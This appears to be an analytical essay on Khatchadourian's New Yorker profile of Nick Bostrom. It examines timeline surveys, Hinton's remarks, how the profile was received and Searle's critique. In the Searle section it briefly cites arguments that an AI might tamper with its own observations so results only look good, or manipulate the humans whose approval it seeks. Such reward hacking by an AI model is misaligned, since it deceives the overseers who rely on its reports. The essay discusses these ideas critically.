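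Musk's $10 million gift is easy to confirm. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced it on January 15, ten days after the conference ended (CSER, 2015). The Future of Life Institute ran the grant program and on July 1 awarded about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of that, about a sixth.

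Khatchadourian writes that FHI "was about to receive one and a half million dollars from Elon Musk." The amount is right, but the money didn't come only from Musk or go only to FHI. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists $1,500,000 for a joint Oxford–Cambridge center. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a joint £1 million grant to FHI and the Cambridge center, the largest in the program.

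Khatchadourian also mentions that FHI was helping to evaluate the proposals, but he doesn't ask how the organizers kept that job separate from FHI's own application. Oxford said only that all applicants went through "a thorough academic review process."

### The evidence from deep learning

Khatchadourian attributes the new mood to deep learning, which improved sharply after 2010 as researchers got more data and cheap, powerful video-game processors. He gives three main examples.

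The first is ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. On this test a system gets five guesses per picture and fails only if all five are wrong. Google's network had an error rate of 4.8 percent, against about 5 percent for people. The human figure comes mostly from one researcher, Andrej Karpathy, who trained himself on the categories and then labeled 1,500 pictures. A second person, who labeled fewer, was wrong 12 percent of the time. The result therefore showed that a machine could match a practiced person at naming objects.

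The second is DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. In 2013 its researchers gave one program seven Atari games and no instruction except to raise its score. It beat all earlier programs at six of them and an expert human player at three. Khatchadourian adds that it learned to trap its opponent in a boxing game, but that game comes from the larger set of 49 that DeepMind reported on in 2015, not from the original seven. He also heard Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, explain at the Royal Society that the program still failed hopelessly when it had to plan far ahead, know about the world or wait for a reward.

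The third example is a forecast by Poggio, who said in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine and would need at least twenty more years of basic research. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top." When Khatchadourian asked about this, Poggio replied that the network merely associated objects with words and understood nothing. "Maybe human intelligence is the same thing, in which case I am wrong," he added. He may have been right about understanding, but his forecast was about describing images, which Google's network could already do.

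Selman's slides include a similar test of what machines still lacked, credited to Etzioni. A large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam," and the machine has to say whether the ball or the table was Styrofoam. The grammar allows either answer, so the machine has to know that Styrofoam is weak. Selman listed such common sense among the "important unknowns" of 2015, but today's chatbots answer the question easily.

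### The dispute over timing

Russell told Khatchadourian that breakthroughs "can happen overnight," in answer to colleagues who thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about. He gave the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine." The next day Leo Szilard read the remark and, irritated, went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

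Szilard's idea for a nuclear chain reaction came quickly, but the bomb took twelve years. The reaction needed a suitable element, and nobody knew of one until Otto Hahn split uranium in 1938. The story is still a fair warning against trusting an expert who calls something impossible, as Rutherford did with atomic power. But it can't show that a breakthrough is near, and many AI experts have made the opposite mistake of predicting one too soon. Herbert Simon declared in 1957 that machines would match human intelligence "in a visible future."

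Etzioni accepted that the field would one day face Bostrom's questions but disagreed about when. He said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I. in the next five to ten years." Feigenbaum thought AI was "eons away."

Mitchell gave the most useful account of the researchers' disagreement. If the brain is a million separate tricks that evolution found one by one, such as those for smell and for recognizing faces or animals, then AI is very far off, because engineers have few of them. But engineers might already have most of the parts if intelligence comes from some twenty-three general mechanisms working together. Computer vision had not needed a million tricks, and Mitchell no longer felt that there were "gaping holes."

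The Canadian computer scientist Richard Sutton had made a similar point in Puerto Rico. In *Creating Human-level AI*, he went through chess, Go, language and vision. In each case, researchers had expected human insight to be the key, but large-scale search or learning from data had worked better. The second of Mitchell's possibilities has looked more likely in the decade since, because the same general kind of network now handles text, pictures and computer code.

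### What the polls measured

Khatchadourian reports that the median response in Bostrom's poll of AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. He calls such surveys unscientific. The original paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), supports that description, since only 170 of the 549 people invited (31 percent) replied. Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human."

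| Group | Replies | Median year for even odds | Average chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

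The survey's overall median was 2040. Khatchadourian's 2050 matches the median for the most-cited authors, who are probably the best group to quote, but only 29 of them answered. About two-thirds of all replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organized or hosted. These people were much more likely than the other respondents to expect catastrophe, though the groups' estimates of timing were closer.

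The poll is poor evidence for the change of mood Khatchadourian uses it to illustrate. Müller and Bostrom sent out their questions between November 2012 and May 2013, before the Atari results and the captions. Their respondents ranked neural networks fourth among the approaches that would contribute most, behind cognitive science and two others.

Later polls of AI researchers have given different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, reports a median of 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar one a year later. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When asked about the full automation of labor instead, researchers gave a median more than 69 years later.

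The most recent comparable survey ran in April and May 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050. To count, a system must beat all but the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every desk occupation, at no more than five times the cost. This standard is much higher than Müller and Bostrom's "typical human," though it leaves out physical work. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers.

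A forecaster who held all the median views would put even odds at about 2057, not 2050. For the overall chance to be 50 percent, the conditional chance would have to be 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between its values of 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065.

AI had nearly reached one of this panel's forecasts before the survey closed. The experts forecast the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, a measure from the evaluation group METR. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. By May 8, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

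Poggio's mistake of underestimating AI progress was common. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, did worse.

### Three statements from 2015

Etzioni's ten years ended in November 2025. By then general-purpose chatbots could hold a conversation, write software and describe almost any photograph, so something at least remotely like AI had arrived. His statement is true only if "A.I." means a machine equal to people at everything, and that definition leaves "remotely" with no meaning. It was also a doubtful report of opinion in 2015. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median answer among the most-cited authors gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine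 intelligence by 2024. A responsible person could plainly take that possibility seriously without predicting it.

Khatchadourian reports that Sutton saw a 25 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 10 percent chance that it would never come, but he omits Sutton's estimate of 50 percent by 2040. Nobody can score the forecast until 2030. Sutton expected human-level AI sooner than the experts of 2026, who give AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039 even assuming it arrives this century. But his predictions could also be too slow. One of his slides projected that a computer would be world champion at Go in 2025, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017.

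Sutton has not taken recent progress as proof that he was right. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called large language models a dead end because they don't learn on the job. Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, expects later systems to learn from their own experience. His views on control haven't softened since Puerto Rico, where he compared controlling superintelligent machines to slavery, warned that it would create "super-intelligent adversaries," and advised sharing power with the machines. The article includes his dates but not this objection, which is a more radical challenge to Bostrom than Etzioni's.

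Khatchadourian himself made the third statement, that no programmer had ever "created code that can substantially improve itself." He used it to explain why the Asilomar panel doubted an intelligence explosion. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by the company's own models, and people supervised the work. Claude wasn't rewriting itself while it ran, so a strict reader could still defend Khatchadourian's sentence. But I. J. Good's argument requires only machines that help design better machines, and Claude now does that. An explosion would also require each round of improvement to speed up the next, with people no longer setting the pace.

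### Hinton at the Royal Society

Hinton, a central figure in the development of deep learning, gave the keynote at the London meeting. Earlier that day Bostrom had complained that people saw no reason to work on controlling AI because they thought either that it was hopeless or that the problem would solve itself.

As the conference wound down, Khatchadourian found Hinton and Bostrom talking in a crowd of researchers. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and placed himself "in the camp that is hopeless." Bostrom asked whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton answered that political systems would "use it to terrorize people." He believed that agencies such as the National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology.

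Bostrom asked Hinton why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give "the usual arguments," but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

Khatchadourian supplied the comparison to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb; Hinton's answer, as quoted, doesn't mention him. The word "sweet" reminded Khatchadourian of Oppenheimer's remark that when something is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," and leave the debate over its use until the work has succeeded. The quotation is accurate and comes from the 1954 hearing that ended in the loss of Oppenheimer's security clearance. Oppenheimer was explaining why his attitude to the hydrogen bomb had changed once physicists had a workable design, and he added that it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

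Hinton's remark is bleaker than Oppenheimer's because Hinton had already considered the consequences, expected a bad result and carried on, whereas Oppenheimer described scientists who put off the argument about consequences.

Khatchadourian asked Hinton over refreshments whether people could control an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control his parents. A baby can control its mother, he said, because of "biological hardwiring," but otherwise less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

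Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. On May 1 of that year, Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that when people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something so potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark about pursuing what is "technically sweet", but that he no longer did. This makes Khatchadourian's guess that Hinton was echoing Oppenheimer look right, although Hinton could have adopted the comparison after reading it in The New Yorker.

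Hinton had also shortened his timeline. He told the Times he had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, a less distant forecast than the 55-year minimum he gave Bostrom. That same month he wrote on Twitter that he now expected them in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence," which moved his earliest date from 2070 to 2028.

In August 2025, CNN reported that Hinton had proposed at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would still care about people after it became more capable than they are. He said a mother controlled by her baby was the only model we have of a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one. In 2015 he had mentioned the same case as an exception that offered little comfort, because evolution had produced the mother's response to her baby. He now wanted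 engineers to reproduce that response in AI, though he admitted he did not know how they could.

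## How the article was received, and how it compares with other coverage of Bostrom

"The Doomsday Invention" was received warmly, and some of the warmest reviews came from people with a stake in Bostrom's cause. Few critics addressed the article itself; most argued against Bostrom's book, which newspapers and magazines had been reviewing since the summer of 2014.

### The first reactions

The article was online a week before its print date. NextDraft linked to it on November 16, 2015, and the Future of Life Institute recommended it the next day. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, called it "a highly recommended read" and disclosed that Bostrom was on the institute's scientific advisory board and that Khatchadourian had quoted the institute's Max Tegmark. The institute also gained from the publicity, because Khatchadourian made its Puerto Rico conference a turning point in his story.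 Conn retells the Great Filter argument and explains how a chapter on AI outgrew the book Bostrom had planned, but mentions none of the skeptics Khatchadourian interviewed.

A physicist who often met Bostrom at conferences praised the article on a blog. The physicist normally treated futurism as entertainment but made an exception for Bostrom, whom he or she considered a careful thinker, and was surprised to learn from Khatchadourian that Bostrom dislikes science fiction. Another blogger called the article "the best profile yet" of Bostrom, in a post titled *Courage And Spiritual Nobility Are No Match For Machines*. The title comes from Bostrom's summary of a poem he wrote in 1995, about a general who oversleeps, gallops after his troops and realizes he is obsolete when a jet passes overhead. The blogger disputed only Khatchadourian's remark that Bostrom prefers being a cartographer to being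 a polemicist, saying he was "clearly both." Khatchadourian comes close to the same view when he writes that he suspects there is an argument beneath Bostrom's maps, "and perhaps a fear of being forthright about it."

Stowe Boyd, who writes about the future of work, mildly disagreed. He shared a passage from Khatchadourian's article on November 17 but expected AI to take people's jobs, not to produce Skynet, the murderous computer network of the "Terminator" films. Khatchadourian had found that most AI researchers were also busy with nearer problems, such as privacy, unemployment and weapons. When he asked Bostrom about this, Bostrom feared that such work would "swallow up the concerns for the longer term." The disagreement was about what deserves attention. Boyd's forecast doesn't contradict Bostrom's, because machines could take people's jobs first and escape human control later.

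No AI researcher's detailed rebuttal of the article has turned up, nor have any letters about it in The New Yorker's December issues or any substantial discussion of it on Hacker News or LessWrong, two forums whose readers follow the subject closely. Researchers who disagreed with Bostrom could respond to his book instead. Neil Lawrence, who works on machine learning, published counterarguments to the book in *Machine learning futures 6* (2016). He explained that he had read it because of its effect on politicians, physicists and business leaders.

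Lawrence later added a link to a talk from that October by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People." Cegłowski argued, among other things, that great intelligence does not guarantee getting one's way, since even Stephen Hawking would have had trouble getting a cat into its carrier. That is a fair warning against treating intelligence as a magic power, but Bostrom is worried about the kind of power that people as a species have over cats, such as deciding where they live and whether they breed.

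Ordinary readers had raised the main complaints before Khatchadourian's article appeared. In MetaFilter's *Trying to reduce the odds of a catastrophe by .0001%* (2015), a discussion from May of that year, the most popular early reply protested that climate change "is the catastrophe that is actually happening to us." Another commenter thought people who study existential risk "seem like theologians who were born too late for theology." So people were already saying that the debate is really about religion when Jaron Lanier made that charge to Khatchadourian.

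### Other writers on Bostrom

Khatchadourian thought the popular press had reduced both sides of the AI debate to caricature, with headlines that predicted either doom or a reprieve from it. Some earlier coverage was better. Ross Andersen interviewed Bostrom for The Atlantic in March 2012 and asked him why anyone should put future risks ahead of present suffering. Bostrom answered that a person's distance in time matters no more than distance in space, since nobody becomes less valuable by moving to another continent.

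Andersen returned to Bostrom and his colleagues in "Omens," a 2013 essay for Aeon. The blog post *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?* called the essay "marvelous" and quoted its account of an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, through a small speaker or a text channel. Khatchadourian later illustrated the same idea with a DeLorean. The first part of "The Doomsday Invention" is also titled "Omens," though this may be a coincidence. Magazine readers could have read about Bostrom, his institute and his oracle in Andersen's essay more than two years before Khatchadourian's article.

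*Superintelligence* then brought many more writers to the subject. A MetaFilter post, *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, collected reviews from The Economist, CNN, the Financial Times, The Guardian and The Telegraph. The Economist's reviewer complained of "speculations built upon plausible conjecture" but still found the book valuable, according to the reference page *Superintelligence* (2021). House, the magazine of the private club chain Soho House, ran a short profile of Bostrom by a writer named Alex. In February 2015 MIT Technology Review published a longer essay, *Our Fear of Artificial Intelligence* (Ford, 2015).

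| Writer | Date | Format and access | Main image | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist's reviewer | August 2014 | Book review | A second intelligent species on Earth | The reviewer finds the prospect remote |
| Alex | 2014 | Short profile from one meeting in London | Gorillas, whose fate depends on people | None |
| John Searle | October 2014 | Review of two books | A machine with no mind | Searle himself |
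| Ford | February 2015 | Essay on ideas about AI | People as a "boot loader" for machines | Ford leans toward them |
| Khatchadourian | November 2015 | Long profile, with visits to Oxford and London | Sparrows raising an owl | Interviews with several AI researchers |

Ford's image comes from Elon Musk, who hoped that humanity was not "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Longreads (2015) highlighted the passage in which Ford contrasts this fear with the optimistic expectation that machines will soon design their own hardware. Cosmos' *Do we really need to worry about artificial intelligence?* summarized the essay as a "reality check" whose message was that there was nothing to worry about yet.

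Khatchadourian added time with Bostrom and a serious attempt to interview skeptics, though he wasn't alone in consulting them. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines*, a feature on Bostrom and Tegmark, quotes Daniela Rus, the director of MIT's main AI laboratory, as saying of the singularity that "it rarely comes up." The feature also calls the comparison with overpopulation on Mars "widely repeated," so Khatchadourian was passing on a stock reply when he quoted it.

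The House profile drew on a single meeting with Bostrom. He explained that even a global nuclear war would probably leave survivors in temperate regions, so it would not count as an existential risk. Alex asked whether Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm, would make machines safe. Bostrom replied that a machine might obey by preventing anyone from being born, or by sealing everybody in a cocoon and feeding them nutrients. This example illustrates the control problem better than Khatchadourian's DeLorean does, because the machine follows its instruction perfectly and the result is still horrible.

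Alex was less careful with dates, reporting that the experts Bostrom had surveyed expected human-level AI within fifty or sixty years. In Bostrom's poll, the dates for a 50 percent chance were well before that. Alex may have used 2075, the median year for 90 percent confidence.

In an introduction written ten years later, Alex recalled finding Bostrom "just a tiny bit nutty" and not deeply committed to preventing the rise of AI. Bostrom had come to London to speak at Westminster, probably to members of Parliament who wanted a technological advantage for Britain. He had admitted that the best way to get that advantage would be to invest in a very powerful computer, though this would also bring superintelligence closer. Khatchadourian, by contrast, saw "messianic urgency" in Bostrom's book.

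Both impressions have some support. Khatchadourian also heard Bostrom tell the Royal Society that "it would be tragic if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity." Readers who remembered that sentence would have been less surprised by Bostrom's 2026 argument for moving quickly toward superintelligence.

Tim Adams's interview with Bostrom appeared in the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, The Observer, in June 2016, seven months after Khatchadourian's article. Its headline, "We're like children playing with a bomb," comes from a passage in *Superintelligence* that Khatchadourian had quoted in his second paragraph. Both men had reason to read the book, so Adams did not necessarily find the image in The New Yorker.

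### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle made the most radical criticism of Bostrom in this period. His review of *Superintelligence*, "What Your Computer Can't Know," appeared in The New York Review of Books of October 9, 2014. Khatchadourian doesn't mention the review, although its objection differed from that of most skeptics in his article. They mostly said that superintelligence was a long way off, while Searle denied that it could be dangerous in Bostrom's sense.

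Searle was already famous for the "Chinese room," a thought experiment from 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book for matching symbols. The answers seem fluent to people outside, but the person inside understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it too only manipulates symbols by rules.

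His review extends this argument from understanding to motives. A computer that isn't conscious has no real beliefs or desires, he argued, and without desires it can't decide to destroy anyone. He concluded that nobody need fear computers "rising up and killing us" on their own initiative. He anticipated the reply that only behavior matters, and agreed that consciousness doesn't matter for flying airplanes or winning at chess. But people who fear a malicious machine fear its motives, and he thought an unconscious machine couldn't have any.

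Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle "has this backwards." Hibbard argued that a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian whether or not it is conscious, which is why Google worked so hard to make its cars safe. He also described two other dangers that don't require malice. A machine built to seek good results might tamper with its own observations so that the results only looked good, and one built to seek human approval might alter the humans.

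Searle concedes much of what Bostrom needs. In *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström quotes him as finding it "easy to imagine" that a conscious person could program robots to kill. An unconscious machine can therefore pursue a deadly goal. Khatchadourian's example of Eurisko suggests that such a machine could also adopt a harmful plan that nobody had programmed into it. Eurisko found, without being told, that sinking its own damaged ships won games, and it didn't need to want anything in Searle's sense to do so.

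Searle can't use the Chinese room to argue that a machine without understanding would never be clever enough to threaten anyone, because his argument depends on the room giving perfect answers.

A reader in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Searle vs Bostrom* also criticized Searle's comparison of human thought with a spell-checking program on a laptop. The reader wrote that the two obviously differ, but that this doesn't show that no computer system could ever have a mental life.

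The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) found Searle persuasive. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) argued that Searle and the roboticist Rodney Brooks had misread Bostrom. MIRI was formerly the Singularity Institute, so it was defending its own cause. It suggested that people were reacting to the word "AI" instead of to Bostrom's claims. For example, someone who spends the day testing programs that find edges in pictures would naturally mistake a warning about AI for a fear of evil robots. MIRI still praised Brooks for dispelling myths about what current systems could do.

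Searle's argument about consciousness is much more damaging to Bostrom's expected-value calculation than to the control problem. Bostrom's largest estimates of what extinction would destroy count people simulated on computers. If Searle is right, those simulations would have no experiences, and 10⁵² of them would be worth nothing. Bostrom takes the possibility of an empty future seriously, and in *Superintelligence* he uses the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a world of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them.

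### Evidence of influence

Bostrom and his subject were already known before Khatchadourian's article came out. Foreign Policy had included Bostrom in its list of the top 100 global thinkers in 2009, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, and Musk and Bill Gates had both recommended it. Ough adds that Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had called it the best thing he had seen on the topic, and that Bostrom had briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015.

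The article's most lasting use has been as a source on Bostrom's life. Ough interviewed Bostrom, but he still quotes The New Yorker's description of the day in the forest clearing, "a euphoric insight into the possibilities of learning and achievement." He also writes that the philosopher Derek Parfit "was said to have" received *Superintelligence* as a "work of importance," which is Khatchadourian's wording. But Khatchadourian states as fact that Bostrom tried stand-up comedy as a student, while Ough calls this an FHI legend and says that few colleagues, if any, ever saw the rumored footage.

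Wikipedia's biography of Bostrom cites the article for his schooldays. Bostrom's own website still links to it, as "New Yorker profile (old)."

Teachers have also used Khatchadourian's article and Ford's essay. A University of Southern California course has a copy of the article in its readings folder, printed in April 2020 under the web title "The Philosopher of Doomsday." An online casebook for a fall 2019 course on the ethics and governance of AI includes the essay. One course for each is too little evidence to call either piece a standard text.

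Some later users present the article as more one-sided than it is. One online bibliography lists the article with an AI-generated abstract stating that AI "poses existential risks to humanity" comparable to nuclear war and that readers must remain vigilant. Khatchadourian attributed the first claim to Bostrom and never made the second. The abstract also leaves out the skeptics, as Conn did.

Bostrom thought the campaign for attention had succeeded within a few years. He told Andy Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that one aim of *Superintelligence*, getting people to take the risk seriously, "had been achieved" in the sense that the field no longer needed more alarm. He now worried that AI developers would feel "painted as villains" and close ranks. Doomsday headlines make that more likely. Khatchadourian's article was probably less likely to provoke this reaction than its title, because he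 let researchers explain why they doubted Bostrom and why they kept working.

It is much harder to show that the article changed how other journalists wrote. A shared argument or image, such as the one in Adams's headline, is weak evidence because Bostrom repeated his examples to other journalists and most of them are in his book. Later reuse of something only Khatchadourian had reported would be better evidence. Ough reused his reporting on Bostrom's youth, but he was writing a history of FHI and needed biographical facts. The other obvious candidate is Hinton's remark that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet", but people who repeat it are using Khatchadourian's reporting without necessarily adopting his approach.

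### Later articles in The New Yorker

The magazine's later articles on AI risk differ from Khatchadourian's in form or central figure. Tad Friend's "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?" (2018) is an essay, not a profile. Joshua Rothman's 2023 article is a profile of Hinton, a researcher whom Bostrom had questioned about his motives eight years earlier and who was now warning about AI himself.

Like Khatchadourian, Rothman made a long visit and paid close attention to his subject's private life. But New Yorker writers had reported profiles this way for decades, and Khatchadourian had done the same with Julian Assange, so the similarity is better evidence of the magazine's habits than of the influence of "The Doomsday Invention."

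Andrew Marantz's "Among the A.I. Doomsayers" (2024) describes a social scene in the San Francisco Bay Area where people who fear AI argue with "accelerationists" who want it sooner. Rothman's "Two Paths for A.I." (2025) compares a forecast of superintelligence within a few years with the view of two Princeton computer scientists that AI is a normal technology and will spread slowly.

By then, writers no longer needed one eccentric philosopher to introduce the subject. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and Hinton had left Google the following spring. Those events are enough to explain the change of framing without "The Doomsday Invention," and reporters would have gone to Hinton because of them even if Khatchadourian had never met him.
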